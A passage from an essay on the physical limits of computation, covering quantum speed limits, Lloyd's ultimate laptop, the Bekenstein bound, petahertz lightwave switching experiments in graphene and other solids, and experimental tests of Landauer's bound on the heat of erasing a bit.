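The Margolus-Levitin limit requires an energy of h/(4 x 10^-15 s), or 1.7 x 10^-19 joules, for a flip in one femtosecond. This is about one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt, and about 40 kT at room temperature.

One electronvolt is also around the energy of a covalent bond in biological molecules, according to Reilly and Lloyd (2025) in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. Sandberg's figure of 6 x 10^-19 joules is nearly four times larger and would allow a flip every 0.28 femtoseconds. His cut-off of 10^15 transitions a second is stricter because it matches a rule that requires an energy of h times the transition rate, four times the Margolus-Levitin minimum. Depending on the bond and the rule, the fastest flip for matter that stays solid takes between about 0.3 and 1 femtosecond.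 A flip ten times faster than de Garis's would need ten electronvolts, enough to break almost any bond.

Atoms contain far more energy than this, but nearly all of it is in their mass, and a machine could use that energy only by destroying the atoms. The full mass-energy of a carbon atom, 1.8 x 10^-9 joules, would allow about 10^25 flips a second, ten orders of magnitude more than de Garis assumed.

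As Sandberg noted, a switch needs this energy while it flips but doesn't have to turn it into heat. In the system that swings between two states, the average energy never changes. Lloyd describes a logic gate that takes energy from a store such as a battery and returns it after the operation.

Returning the energy at every flip is still very demanding. Even if each atom held only the minimum energy for a femtosecond flip, an Avogadro machine that gave off 100 watts could lose no more than six parts in 10^19 of that energy per flip.

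Having enough energy doesn't make a device fast. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the "5 nm" generation uses about 10^-16 joules per operation. By the Margolus-Levitin limit, that energy would allow a flip in under two attoseconds (an attosecond is a thousandth of a femtosecond), but each cycle of a three-gigahertz chip takes 200 million times longer. Reilly and Lloyd attribute the gap to the millions of electrons that each logic gate moves.

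A device can also reach the limit and still be slow. Lloyd notes that the nuclear spins in some early quantum computers flip as fast as their energy allows. But a spin's energy in a magnetic field is so small that a hydrogen nucleus in a one-tesla field needs at least about 12 nanoseconds, or 12 million femtoseconds, to flip.

The simple form of the Margolus-Levitin limit applies to an isolated system whose forces stay constant. In the laser experiments of the next section, an outside pulse changes the forces during the flip. For this case, Deffner and Campbell give a version of the Mandelstam-Tamm limit that uses the energy spread averaged over the whole process.

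### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked what the laws of physics would allow if engineering were no obstacle. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, and it uses all of its mass-energy, 9 x 10^16 joules, for computing. At the maximum rate of 4E/h, it performs 5.4 x 10^50 operations a second.

Lloyd calculated its memory from entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. A system with N possible states can store log2 N bits, so the largest possible memory is set by the largest possible entropy for that energy and volume. An exact calculation would require a complete theory of matter and gravity, so Lloyd treated the contents of the litre as pure radiation, as cosmologists do for the early universe. With a kilogram's worth of energy, that radiation would have a temperature of 5.9 x 10^8 kelvin and could store 2.1 x 10^31 bits. The result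 is not very sensitive to the approximation, since including 10,000 times as many kinds of particle in the radiation would increase the memory only tenfold.

A laptop that used all of this memory would look from outside like a small piece of the Big Bang. Lloyd assumed complete control over its state, which he admitted would be hard to achieve, but allowed for some errors. Each error puts unwanted information into the machine, which must radiate it away. By his estimate, the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, about 4 x 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, roughly the output of the Sun.

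Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. The electromagnetic forces in such matter limit each bit to about 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 10^40. In 2008, de Garis gave the same total for his hand-held machine. Lloyd presented his total as an upper limit and said other problems would remain, such as getting data in and out. At 10^12 bits a second, reading the 10^24 bits of an Avogadro machine one after another would take more than 30,000 years.

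| One kilogram as | Bits | Operations per second | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 | 10^15 |
| Lloyd's laptop, one litre | 2 x 10^31 | 5 x 10^50 | 3 x 10^19 |
| A black hole | 4 x 10^16 | 5 x 10^50 | 10^34 |

Ordinary matter falls six orders of magnitude short of Lloyd's ultimate laptop in memory and nearly eleven short in speed. Lloyd concluded that engineers may find the limits on memory easier to approach. One bit per atom, which de Garis treated as the final limit on density, is the limit for machines made of atoms and is far below the fundamental limit.

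The black hole is the most speculative case. A kilogram of matter would have to shrink to a radius of 1.5 x 10^-27 metres, and the hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Nobody knows whether it could take in a program and give back an answer.

### The Bekenstein bound

Bekenstein found a more general limit on memory. A system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

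I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so with a kilogram of energy inside it could hold up to 1.6 x 10^42 bits. Lloyd's count for the same energy and volume is almost eleven orders of magnitude lower.

The gap comes from the energy each bit needs. The bound would let a bit in that sphere require as little as 6 x 10^-26 joules, the energy of a photon with a wavelength of 3.5 metres. But the sphere is only about 12 centimetres across, so the longest waves that fit inside it are about 25 times shorter, and they come in only a few patterns. Storing 10^31 bits takes an enormous number of patterns, which only much shorter, higher-energy waves can provide. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit needs about 4 x 10^-15 joules, the energy of an X-ray photon.

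Only black holes reach the Bekenstein bound. A black hole with a radius of 6.2 centimetres would have about seven times the mass of the Earth. So the bound holds for a kilogram of matter in a litre but isn't very informative, and Lloyd's entropy count is a much better guide to how much information that kilogram could store.

In relativity, clocks run at different rates in different places, so a programmer could get an answer sooner by leaving a computer where time runs fast and waiting where it runs slowly. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that energy limits this speed-up. If the programmer and the computer can withstand energies up to E, the speed-up can grow by at most a factor of roughly e (about 2.7) in each time interval of ħ/E. They see the Bekenstein bound as the equivalent limit for memory.

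### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's speeds assume that each operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state, as flipping a bit does, but computation doesn't always require this. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed quantum computers that perform any number of operations while passing through only about three orthogonal states.

The design develops an idea of Richard Feynman's. The computer has working bits and a clock, which is a row of sites with a single marker on it. Whenever the marker hops to the next site, the working bits undergo the next operation in the program. The marker moves like a particle along a line. If it were always at one definite site, each hop would produce a new orthogonal state, and the speed limit would apply to every operation.

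A quantum particle can instead spread over many sites at once, like a wave. For a program of G operations, Jordan makes the wave about G sites wide. He adds G blank steps before the program, where the wave starts, and G blank steps after it, where the wave ends. When the wave reaches the final blank steps, every part of it has passed through the whole program, so the working bits hold the finished answer. The wave moves only twice its own width and passes through about three positions that don't overlap, however large G is.

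A broad wave like this needs very little energy. In the basic version, the average energy falls in proportion to 1/G², while the number of operations per second falls only in proportion to 1/G, so the ratio of speed to energy grows with G without limit. The time of each operation is very uncertain at such low energy, but the operations stay in order because the marker can't reach site six without going through site five. The wave also widens as it travels, but in Jordan's worked example, with 2G blank steps at each end, the machine still finishes with a probability of at least 88%.

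Jordan concluded that energy alone puts no upper limit on the speed of computing. The basic version of his machine slows down as the program gets longer, but its energy falls faster than its speed. A second version, in which the wave keeps its shape, runs at a constant speed while its energy spread shrinks. To speed up either version without giving it more energy, he would have to strengthen the forces between its parts by a factor of G or G². It is still unknown whether another design could avoid this with forces of limited strength, or whether machines with so little energy could work despite noise and imperfect parts.

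Later work has mostly accepted the construction. Deffner and Campbell repeat Jordan's conclusion in their review. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, distinguish gates that produce an orthogonal state from "simple" gates that change the state only slightly. They show that a large black hole, modeled as a computer that performs its operations one after another, has to use simple gates, so Lloyd's assumption fails there. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) similarly argues that a quantum computer that searches by changing its state gradually reaches a nearly orthogonal state only once in the whole search, so we can infer little from the speed limits about how much energy the search needs.

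*Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) keeps the assumption that every operation leads to an orthogonal state, and finds that a computer's power limits its rate of operations. Woods defines power as the computer's initial energy divided by a fixed running time. If the system that controls the gates behaves classically, doubling the rate of operations takes four times the power. With quantum control, it can take as little as twice the power.

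The assumption looks right for de Garis's machine. He counted flips of individual atoms, each from a definite 0 to a definite 1, and Jordan agrees that every gate in a classical computer leads to an orthogonal state. At room temperature, a wave with much less energy than kT would also need almost perfect isolation from the atoms around it. Jordan's objection therefore weakens Lloyd's general claim more than it weakens the figure of one electronvolt for a femtosecond flip.

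Jordan also suggested assumptions that would restore a general limit. If bits can't be closer than some minimum distance, and no signal travels faster than light, then two neighbours can't interact in less time than light takes to travel between them. In solid silicon, neighbouring atoms are about 0.235 nanometres apart, and light covers that distance in about 0.8 attoseconds. A limit set by that spacing would allow operations a thousand times faster than de Garis assumed.

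The strength of the electric force gives a tighter figure. Lloyd calculated that when two charged particles interact only through electric attraction or repulsion, a logic operation takes about 215 times as long as light takes to travel between them, whatever the distance. For neighbouring atoms in silicon, that is about 0.17 femtoseconds.

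## Femtosecond switches in the laboratory

A flip in one femtosecond takes at least about one electronvolt, which solid matter can hold without breaking apart. Since the early 2010s, physicists have steered electric currents in solids on roughly this timescale with the electric field of very short laser pulses. They call this work lightwave electronics or petahertz electronics, after the frequency of 10^15 cycles a second. Some results have led to talk of computers a million times faster than today's.

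Such claims tend to run together four things:

- the transition time, which is how long one change from off to on takes
- the repetition rate, which is how many changes a device makes per second
- a single working logic gate
- a gate that can drive other gates, which a computer needs because it links millions of them together

To drive other gates, a gate needs gain, the ability to strengthen a signal, as a transistor does. It also needs fan-out, the ability to feed several gates at once, and its output must be the same kind of signal as its input.

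### Why processors run at a few gigahertz

The fastest transistors switch in about a picosecond (1,000 femtoseconds). *Ultrafast Current Switching from Quantum Geometry in Semimetals* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites an indium phosphide transistor that in 2015 amplified signals at one terahertz (10^12 cycles a second). According to *Multi-petahertz electron interference in Cr:Al2O3 solid-state material*, transistors have reached a limit in this range because their electrons' energies take time to respond to a changing voltage.

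A three-gigahertz processor has a clock cycle of 333 picoseconds. In that time a signal typically has to pass through twenty or more gates, each of which has to charge its wires and the inputs of the gates it feeds. The cycle also has to be long enough for the slowest path on the chip. Designers could shorten the cycle somewhat, but heat has discouraged them since the mid-2000s. A transistor that switched much faster wouldn't remove the delay in the wires or the heat.

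### How light drives a current

The electric field of light with a wavelength of 800 nanometres, just beyond visible red, completes a cycle in 2.7 femtoseconds. It pushes the electrons in a solid one way and then the other, and over a long pulse these pushes cancel. A pulse of only about two cycles can be lopsided, with one strong peak to the right and weaker ones to the left. Physicists control this asymmetry through the carrier-envelope phase, the position of the wave's peaks within the pulse. Shifting the phase by half a cycle reverses the field, so the strong peak points left.

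In *Light-field driven currents in graphene* (2016), Higuchi, Heide and colleagues used this to control a current in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Ordinary metals screen out light's electric field, but graphene is so thin and has so few free electrons that the field gets through. The team sent 5.4-femtosecond pulses, 80 million a second, at a strip four micrometres long between two gold electrodes. A current flowed without any applied voltage, and its direction depended on the phase of the pulses.

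Quantum interference explains why some current remains after the pulse has gone. Electrons in graphene can occupy two energy bands, a lower one that is mostly full and an upper one that is mostly empty, and the bands touch at certain values of momentum. When the field drives an electron close to such a point, part of its wave crosses into the upper band and the rest stays behind. Half a cycle later the field drives the electron back and the wave splits again. The electron therefore has two routes into the upper band, which can reinforce or cancel each other. The outcome depends on the waveform and on the electron's initial momentum, so more electrons end up moving one way than the other, which leaves a current.

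The team's model predicted that the current would reverse as the field grew stronger. It did, at about 2 volts per nanometre, according to *Strong-field physics in graphene*, by the same group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. The splitting and recombining take about a femtosecond, while collisions between electrons take tens of femtoseconds. But the team measured only the average current over many pulses, so this timing comes from the model.

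*Subcycle videography of lightwave-driven Landau-Zener-Majorana transitions in graphene* (2026) provides more direct evidence, with images of how the momenta of electrons in graphene change during a single cycle of light. The light had a lower frequency, 30 terahertz, so half a cycle lasted about 17 femtoseconds. When the light's field reversed, the pattern of momenta turned into its mirror image.

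### A logic gate made with two pulses

*Light-field control of real and virtual charge carriers* (Boolakee, Heide and colleagues, 2022) reports a logic gate based on this effect. The paper distinguishes real charge carriers, which stay excited after the pulse, from virtual ones, which the field displaces only during the pulse. Real carriers can travel through the graphene to the gold electrodes, but virtual carriers contribute to the current only near the gold, which captures some of them during the pulse.

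Real and virtual carriers respond most strongly to phases a quarter of a cycle apart, so the team could distinguish them. In a strip five micrometres long, where the laser hardly touched the gold, they found only the current from real carriers, up to 27 picoamperes (a picoampere is 10^-12 amperes). In a one-micrometre strip, the virtual carriers supplied up to 94 picoamperes and the real ones about 42.

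For the gate, the team aimed one pulse at the middle of the graphene and another at its edge. The phase of each pulse represented a 0 or a 1, and the currents from the two pulses added together. The four combinations of inputs gave +4, +1, -4 and -6 picoamperes. If a current above +2 picoamperes counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. This is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone.

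At 80 million pulse pairs a second, however, 4 picoamperes is about a third of an electron per pair, too little to read the result of a single gate operation. The team averaged each measurement over seven seconds, or 560 million pairs. In their simulations, the current from real carriers also took about 100 femtoseconds to die away.

### The limit near one petahertz

Ossiander, Golyari and colleagues (2022), in *The speed limit of optoelectronics*, asked how fast any solid could respond. They used lithium fluoride, an insulator whose electrons need 13.6 electronvolts to break free. An ultraviolet pulse freed some of them within about 1.4 femtoseconds, making the crystal conductive. A second pulse of visible light pushed the freed electrons sideways, which moved charge in two nearby electrodes. The team traced the waveform of the visible light by varying the delay between the pulses, and a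 separate method confirmed the result.

They then made the visible pulse stronger. Above 2.4 volts per nanometre, the current no longer followed the field accurately. The field was now driving some electrons into a second energy band, where electrons with the same momentum move in the opposite direction.

This leads to a limit. A short burst of electrons has to contain a wide range of energies, for the same reason that a short click contains many sound frequencies. To stay clear of the second band, the electrons have to start in the lower half of the first. If that band has a width of ΔE, the switching time Δτ must satisfy

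Δτ × ΔE/2 > 3.66 electronvolt-femtoseconds.

Lithium fluoride has an unusually wide band of 6.2 electronvolts, which gives a minimum of 1.2 femtoseconds. The team concluded that solid devices could work at up to about one petahertz. So de Garis's femtosecond is close to both the limit for currents in solids and the limit that chemical bonds impose.

The experiment switched the crystal on in about a femtosecond but didn't switch it off nearly as fast. The freed electrons last for about half a picosecond, several hundred times longer than it takes to free them. The researchers say that for switching in rapid succession, each signal has to leave the active region before the next arrives. They expect electrons to cover a few nanometres per femtosecond at best, so the active region could be only a few nanometres long, whereas the electrodes in one version of their experiment were a millimetre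 apart.

### The 630-attosecond transistor

An experiment at the University of Arizona led to the boldest claims. In *Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene*, Sennary, Shah and colleagues (2025) put silicon between two pieces of graphene. Electrons can tunnel from the graphene into the silicon, so currents that would cancel out in a symmetrical strip produce a measurable signal. The device works in air at room temperature, whereas the Erlangen gate needed a vacuum.

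The team hit it with 20,000 pairs of 6.5-femtosecond pulses a second and slowly varied the delay between the pulses in each pair. As the delay changed by 630 attoseconds, the current fell from 29 nanoamperes to less than 1. The team reported a switching speed of 1.6 petahertz, which is one divided by 630 attoseconds.

The 630-attosecond turn-off time was calculated from the period of the light, not observed directly. At a wavelength of 750 nanometres, a cycle lasts 2.5 femtoseconds, and an oscillation falls from its peak to zero in a quarter of that, or 625 attoseconds. The detector takes milliseconds to respond, so each reading averages over dozens of pulse pairs. To change the delay between pulses, the researchers moved mirrors by about 95 nanometres and measured the average again. These measurements are good evidence that the current depends on the instantaneous field, but they don't establish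 that the device could perform 1.6 x 10^15 operations a second.

Interference between the two beams could also make the current rise and fall with the delay. The team replaced the device with a power meter, saw the power vary by only 10%, and estimated that at least 25 of the 29 nanoamperes did not come from interference. But this check can understate the interference, because beams that meet at an angle form bright and dark stripes, and a meter that collects the whole beam averages them out. I-V curves typical of tunnelling also support the team's account. In the team's simulations, the current remained when they removed the absorption of light and almost vanished when they stopped the field from accelerating the electrons. However, they had built the tunnelling into the model and chosen its strength themselves.

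The paper also describes several logic gates. For most of them, one input is whether the laser is on and the other is a steady voltage, so they don't demonstrate femtosecond speeds. In the "petahertz" NOT gate, the input is the delay between the pulses, which is set by a moving mirror.

### Switches that use only light

In an all-optical switch, one light signal controls another, so the output doesn't have to be converted from a current back into light. In 2022 a Caltech group demonstrated one that switched within tens of femtoseconds, using pulses of tens of femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). They made it in lithium niobate, a crystal in which light waves can affect each other. *Reconfigurable ultrafast perovskite polariton logic gates via nonlinear dynamics* (2026) describes AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates in a single microscopic wire of perovskite, a light-emitting crystal. Two laser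 beams are the inputs, and the output is light from a selected part of the wire's emission. The OR and XOR gates use the same beams at the same power and differ only in which part of the emission the researchers count.

In *Coherent Control of High-Order Lightwave Currents in Gate-Tunable Bilayer Graphene*, Chan, Kim and Yao (2026) drove currents in a double layer of graphene with pairs of terahertz pulses, and used voltages on two gate electrodes to change how the material responded. They could reverse the current's phase or bring it to zero. A terahertz cycle lasts about a picosecond, so the technique gives more control over the current but doesn't make switching faster.

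### "A million times faster"

In a 2024 preprint of the Arizona paper, Sennary and colleagues called their device ready for "immediate integration" into transistors "nearly six orders of magnitude faster". They repeated this in a conference abstract, *Attosecond quantum current switching*, but in the abstract of the published paper they make the milder claim that the approach is suitable for developing such devices. A 2025 report by the trade site Optics.org, *Arizona developing first petahertz-speed phototransistor*, gives two different figures for the expected speedup: computers "millions of times faster" in the introduction, and "over 1,000 times" in the main text.

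The two figures plausibly come from different comparisons. Dividing 1.6 petahertz by a processor's clock rate of three gigahertz gives about 500,000, but this compares the transition time of one device with the clock rate of a whole computer. Comparing the device's transition time with the picosecond transition of a fast transistor gives a factor of about 1,600.

| Experiment | Material | Pulses | Energy of each pulse | Fastest change reported |
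|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higuchi and colleagues | Graphene | 5.4 fs, 80 million a second | Up to about 1 nJ | About 1 fs, from a model |
| Boolakee and colleagues | Graphene and gold | 6 fs, 80 million a second | About 0.7 nJ | Within one pulse, from a model |
| Ossiander and colleagues | Lithium fluoride | Ultraviolet and visible pairs | 350,000 nJ, before splitting | 1.4 fs to start conducting |
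| Sennary and colleagues | Graphene and silicon | 6.5 fs, 20,000 a second | About 10 nJ | 0.63 fs of delay |

The energies for the three graphene experiments are estimates from the field strength, the pulse length and the size of the laser spot.

All the graphene devices have lower repetition rates than a processor. The Arizona laser fires 20,000 times a second, and a three-gigahertz chip completes 150,000 cycles between shots. Firing the laser more often would help only up to about 1.5 x 10^14 pulses a second, where 6.5-femtosecond pulses would start to overlap. Each pulse also leaves excited electrons that take tens of picoseconds to settle. If every operation had to wait for them, the device would reach only tens of gigahertz, perhaps ten times the rate of today's chips.

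Energy is a bigger problem. Reilly and Lloyd's estimate for a modern transistor was about 10^-16 joules per operation, and each Arizona pulse carries about a hundred million times more. Most of this could be avoided by narrowing the laser spot from 50 micrometres to 0.4 micrometres, about the smallest that ordinary lenses allow at this wavelength. That would cut the energy to around 0.6 picojoules per pulse, but at 1.5 x 10^14 pulses a second, one switch would still need about 100 watts of light. Graphene absorbs only a small part of this, but a computer would have to reuse the rest, and energy is harder to recover from fast switching. The lithium niobate switch needs much less energy per pulse than the focused graphene switch would, but still hundreds of times more than a transistor.

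A focused spot of light is also much larger than a transistor. A spot 0.4 micrometres wide covers the area of about 40 transistors in TSMC's densest N2 logic, and the Arizona spot covers about 600,000. The laser is much larger still. Its one-millijoule pulses pass through a gas-filled fibre and a set of special mirrors to make them short enough. According to Optics.org, the group is working on a version for commercially available equipment.

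Reading the result is slow too. Gommel, Scheffter and colleagues (2025), in *Photonic time stretch fieldoscopy*, note that existing ways of recording near-petahertz fields still scan the delay and average over many pulses. They propose recording a waveform in one shot by stretching it in time, but have tested this only in simulations.

### Connecting one switch to the next

None of the light-driven graphene gates can drive another gate. The Erlangen gate's input is the phase of a laser pulse, and its output is an average current of a few picoamperes. To drive a second gate, this current would have to set the phase of another pulse within femtoseconds, with less than one electron per operation. Graphene devices can have gain, but so far only at lower speeds. *High-speed and high-gain graphene photovoltaic phototransistor gated by a van der Waals* (2026) reports a light detector with a gain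 of 10^8, whose current took 7 microseconds to rise and about 5 to fall.

Researchers generally describe petahertz electronics as being at an early stage. In his 2026 talk *Frontiers in Petahertz Electronics*, Christian Heide, who worked on both Erlangen experiments, said that the field's "analog age" was under way. Physicists can generate currents within a cycle of light and use them to measure waveforms, but have taken only the first steps towards digital operation. Boolakee and colleagues suggest replacing separate pulses with a continuous train of shaped light cycles, and using one burst of real carriers for several operations to save energy. They also expect that metal structures could squeeze the light into a space the size of a transistor. Their simulations suggest that the mechanism would still work in strips as short as 21 nanometres.

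In *Compact Circuit Models for Nanoantenna-Based Lightwave Electronics* (2026), Bechhofer, Ritzkowsky and colleagues at MIT begin to work out how to connect such devices. They start from triangular gold antennas 200 nanometres long, which concentrate light at their tips until electrons tunnel across a small gap. They argue that computing with these antennas requires several logic steps in a row, memory and data transfer, so the devices must influence one another through wires. They see the lack of fast simulation tools as the main obstacle to designing such connected devices. Their model treats the antennas and wires as an electrical circuit and cuts the calculation of the electromagnetic fields from hours to seconds.

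In one of the MIT group's simulations, light strikes an antenna, and the signal travels about 1.7 micrometres along a gold wire to a second antenna at 35% of the speed of light. It arrives after about 20 femtoseconds, roughly thirty times the transition time reported from Arizona. As in an ordinary chip, the wire delays the signal more than the switch does. Shorter wires would reduce the delay, but nobody has tested how charge from one such antenna affects the next. The group found no earlier experiment that could check that part of their model, so they proposed one.

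### De Garis's femtosecond

The experiments support the speed in de Garis's second premise. Light can free electrons in a solid in 1.4 femtoseconds, and the current in graphene depends on changes in the light's field that take about a femtosecond. The band-structure limit of about one petahertz is also consistent with his figure.

But the experiments switched brief currents across many atoms rather than flipping stored bits on single atoms. A graphene strip one micrometre long and 1.8 micrometres wide contains about 70 million atoms, and the current disappears unless electrodes collect it. De Garis also needed each atom to flip again a femtosecond later, under the control of its neighbours and without losing energy. In the experiments, a large external laser controls the switch, the material needs up to tens of picoseconds to recover, and no device passes its result to another at femtosecond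 speed.

Slower switching would reduce the hardware's projected advantage over the brain but not eliminate it. If atoms switched in a picosecond, as the fastest transistors do, the advantage would fall from 23 orders of magnitude to 20. If the heat could be removed, a solid block of present-day memory cells running at three gigahertz would make about 10^26 flips a second, still ten orders of magnitude above his figure for the brain.

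## The minimum heat of erasing a bit

De Garis's machine would need to withstand its own heat as well as switch fast. Part of that heat comes from erasing bits, which means setting each one to a standard value, say 0, by a procedure that works whatever the bit was before. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature of the surroundings and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K this minimum, called the Landauer bound, is 2.9 x 10^-21 joules.

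### Deriving the bound

The simplest memory to analyse is a box that holds a single gas molecule. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule's side stands for 0 (left) or 1 (right). The walls stay at temperature T. To erase the bit:

1. Take out the partition. The molecule now wanders through the whole box, so it no longer matters where it started.
2. Push a piston slowly in from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule is now in the left half.
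3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston. The bit is 0.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V on the piston, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work. Because the piston moves slowly, the molecule stays at the temperature of the walls and its average energy doesn't change. All of the work therefore passes into the surroundings as heat.

The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum on the average heat that any procedure for erasing a random bit releases. The entropy of a system with N equally likely states is k ln N. A random bit has two such states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasure leaves it in one state, with zero entropy. Total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

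Frank's *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* traces the bound to the laws of motion, under which two different states of an isolated system never become the same state. If a memory starts as either 0 or 1 and always ends as 0, the difference between the two cases must remain in the exact motions of the atoms around it. Nobody can keep track of those motions, so the lost bit becomes entropy.

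The minimum heat depends on how unpredictable the bit is. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.33k, so erasing it can release as little as 0.33 kT. Logic gates that discard their inputs can lose more than one bit. With random inputs, an AND gate takes in two bits of information, but its output carries only 0.81 bits because it is 0 three times out of four. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT.

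### What the bound doesn't cover

The bound applies to operations that merge states, and many operations don't. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so two possible states remain two. Copying a bit onto a blank one also has no minimum heat in principle. The pair starts as 00 or 10 and ends as 00 or 11, so there are still two possible states. A computer can also clear the copy with no minimum heat by running this step backwards, as long as the original still exists.

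A reset must be designed to use correlations between stored bits if it is to benefit from them. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, note that these correlations can lower the minimum energy needed for a reset, but that a fixed reset designed for random bits still uses kT ln 2 per bit on any input.

The bound also does not apply to energy that a device stores and then recovers. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that, in an experiment on a bit with a stored energy of 30 kT, a logically reversible operation (one whose input can always be recovered from its output) dissipated only 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer bound. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites a test in which moving charge through a resistor dissipated much less than kT ln 2 when the move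 erased no known information.

Even for true erasure, the bound applies only to the average heat released. Random thermal motion sometimes pushes the memory toward the erased state, so a single erasure can release less than kT ln 2 or even absorb heat.

### Measuring the heat of one bit

Nobody tested the bound directly for about fifty years, partly because 10^-21 joules is so hard to measure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, credit two advances with making a test possible. Physicists learned to calculate the heat from a small particle's path and the forces on it, instead of measuring it directly, and to shape those forces at will.

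*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account of an experiment first published in 2012. A laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second held a silica bead two micrometres wide in water. The bead behaved as if it sat in one of two wells separated by a barrier, one representing 0 and the other 1.

To erase the bit, the team first dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. The bead would hop across the higher barrier by chance about once in 3,000 seconds, and across the lower one about once in 10. They then moved the water past the bead for 5 to 40 seconds, pushing the bead towards the 0 well with steadily increasing force. Finally, they stopped the flow and raised the barrier.

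The heat fell towards the bound as the erasures got slower, and extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT. This agrees well with the bound of 0.69 kT, but the team averaged only over runs in which the bead ended in the intended well, and used a simulation to estimate the heat from everything except the drag, at about 10% of the bound. In their slowest runs, only 80% of the beads reached the intended well. The average heat over all of those runs, including the failures, was 0.26 kT, which is below kT ln 2 but above the minimum of 0.19 kT for an erasure that fails a fifth of the time.

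Jun and colleagues avoided most of these corrections. Every 10 milliseconds, they photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, calculated the force that a chosen pair of wells would exert on it, and applied that force with electrodes. This let them use a barrier of 13 kT between the wells, high enough to prevent accidental hops. By extrapolation, they estimated that erasing a bit takes 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of energy.

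They also ran a control, which is the best evidence that erasure is what requires the energy. They lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle was equally likely to end up on either side. Both states remained possible, and the extrapolated energy requirement was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT.

Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, used bits closer to those in a real memory. Each bit was a flat magnet less than 100 nanometres across that could point in either of two directions. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the directions, and another pushed the magnets into the chosen one. The team traced how the magnetisation lagged behind each field and used this to calculate how much energy the magnets absorbed.

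One set of runs gave (6.1 ± 1.4) × 10^-21 joules and another gave (4.2 ± 0.9) × 10^-21, compared with a bound of 2.8 × 10^-21. These results are compatible with the bound but don't test it precisely, since the first is more than two standard errors above it. The team attributed most of the excess to slight misalignment of the magnets. They left out the energy needed to produce the magnetic fields, which any practical device would have to supply.

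The most precise of these results comes from a cantilever, a tiny springboard that vibrates 1,270 times a second. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, used electrical feedback to give it two resting positions. All 2,000 of their slow erasures succeeded, and the extrapolated energy per erasure was 0.695 ± 0.012 kT.

| Experiment | Memory | Cost of slow erasure (kT) | Duration at which speed adds 1 kT |
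|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Bead in a laser trap | 0.72 | 8 s |
| Jun and colleagues | Particle in a feedback trap | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 21 s |
| Hong and colleagues | Magnets under 100 nm | 1.45 ± 0.35 and 1.0 ± 0.22 | Not measured |
| Dago and colleagues | Vibrating cantilever | 0.695 ± 0.012 | About 0.003 s |

A recent quantum experiment tests a broader relation that has little to do with computers. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) placed two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms side by side, so that atoms could tunnel between them. They separated the clouds by raising a barrier within two milliseconds, then released the clouds at various times and photographed the pattern that formed as the clouds overlapped. The team used these patterns to reconstruct how the clouds' quantum state had changed.

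They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment. A general form of Landauer's principle relates four quantities: the system's change in entropy, the energy passed to the environment, the correlations between system and environment, and the environment's distance from thermal equilibrium. The measurements matched the theory. But the experiment erased no bit, and very little energy flowed into the environment, so it extends the principle without improving the measurement of kT ln 2.

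### Faster erasure costs more

In all the experiments that varied the speed, faster erasure released more heat, roughly kT(ln 2 + B/τ), where τ is the duration of the erasure and B depends on the memory. For the bead, B is about 8 seconds, so a 10-second erasure releases about 1.5 kT, more than twice the minimum of kT ln 2. The extra heat comes mostly from friction with the water.

The cantilever moves in air, where friction is much weaker. Dago and colleagues came within 10% of the bound in a tenth of a second, while earlier experiments needed about 30 seconds.

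Dago and Bellon (2021) show in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* that low friction creates another problem, because the weak contact with the air that reduces friction also keeps heat from escaping. They compare the erasure to squeezing the one-molecule gas too quickly. The gas warms up, its pressure rises, and the piston has to do more work. By their analysis, this part of the work levels off at kT for a well-isolated memory, about 44% above the bound, but moving the wells also takes work against friction, which keeps rising with speed.

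Dago, Ciliberto and Bellon (2023), in *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures*, found that a cantilever used as a memory stays warm long after a fast erasure. If the next erasure starts before the cantilever has cooled, it takes more energy and thermal motion is more likely to spoil the result.

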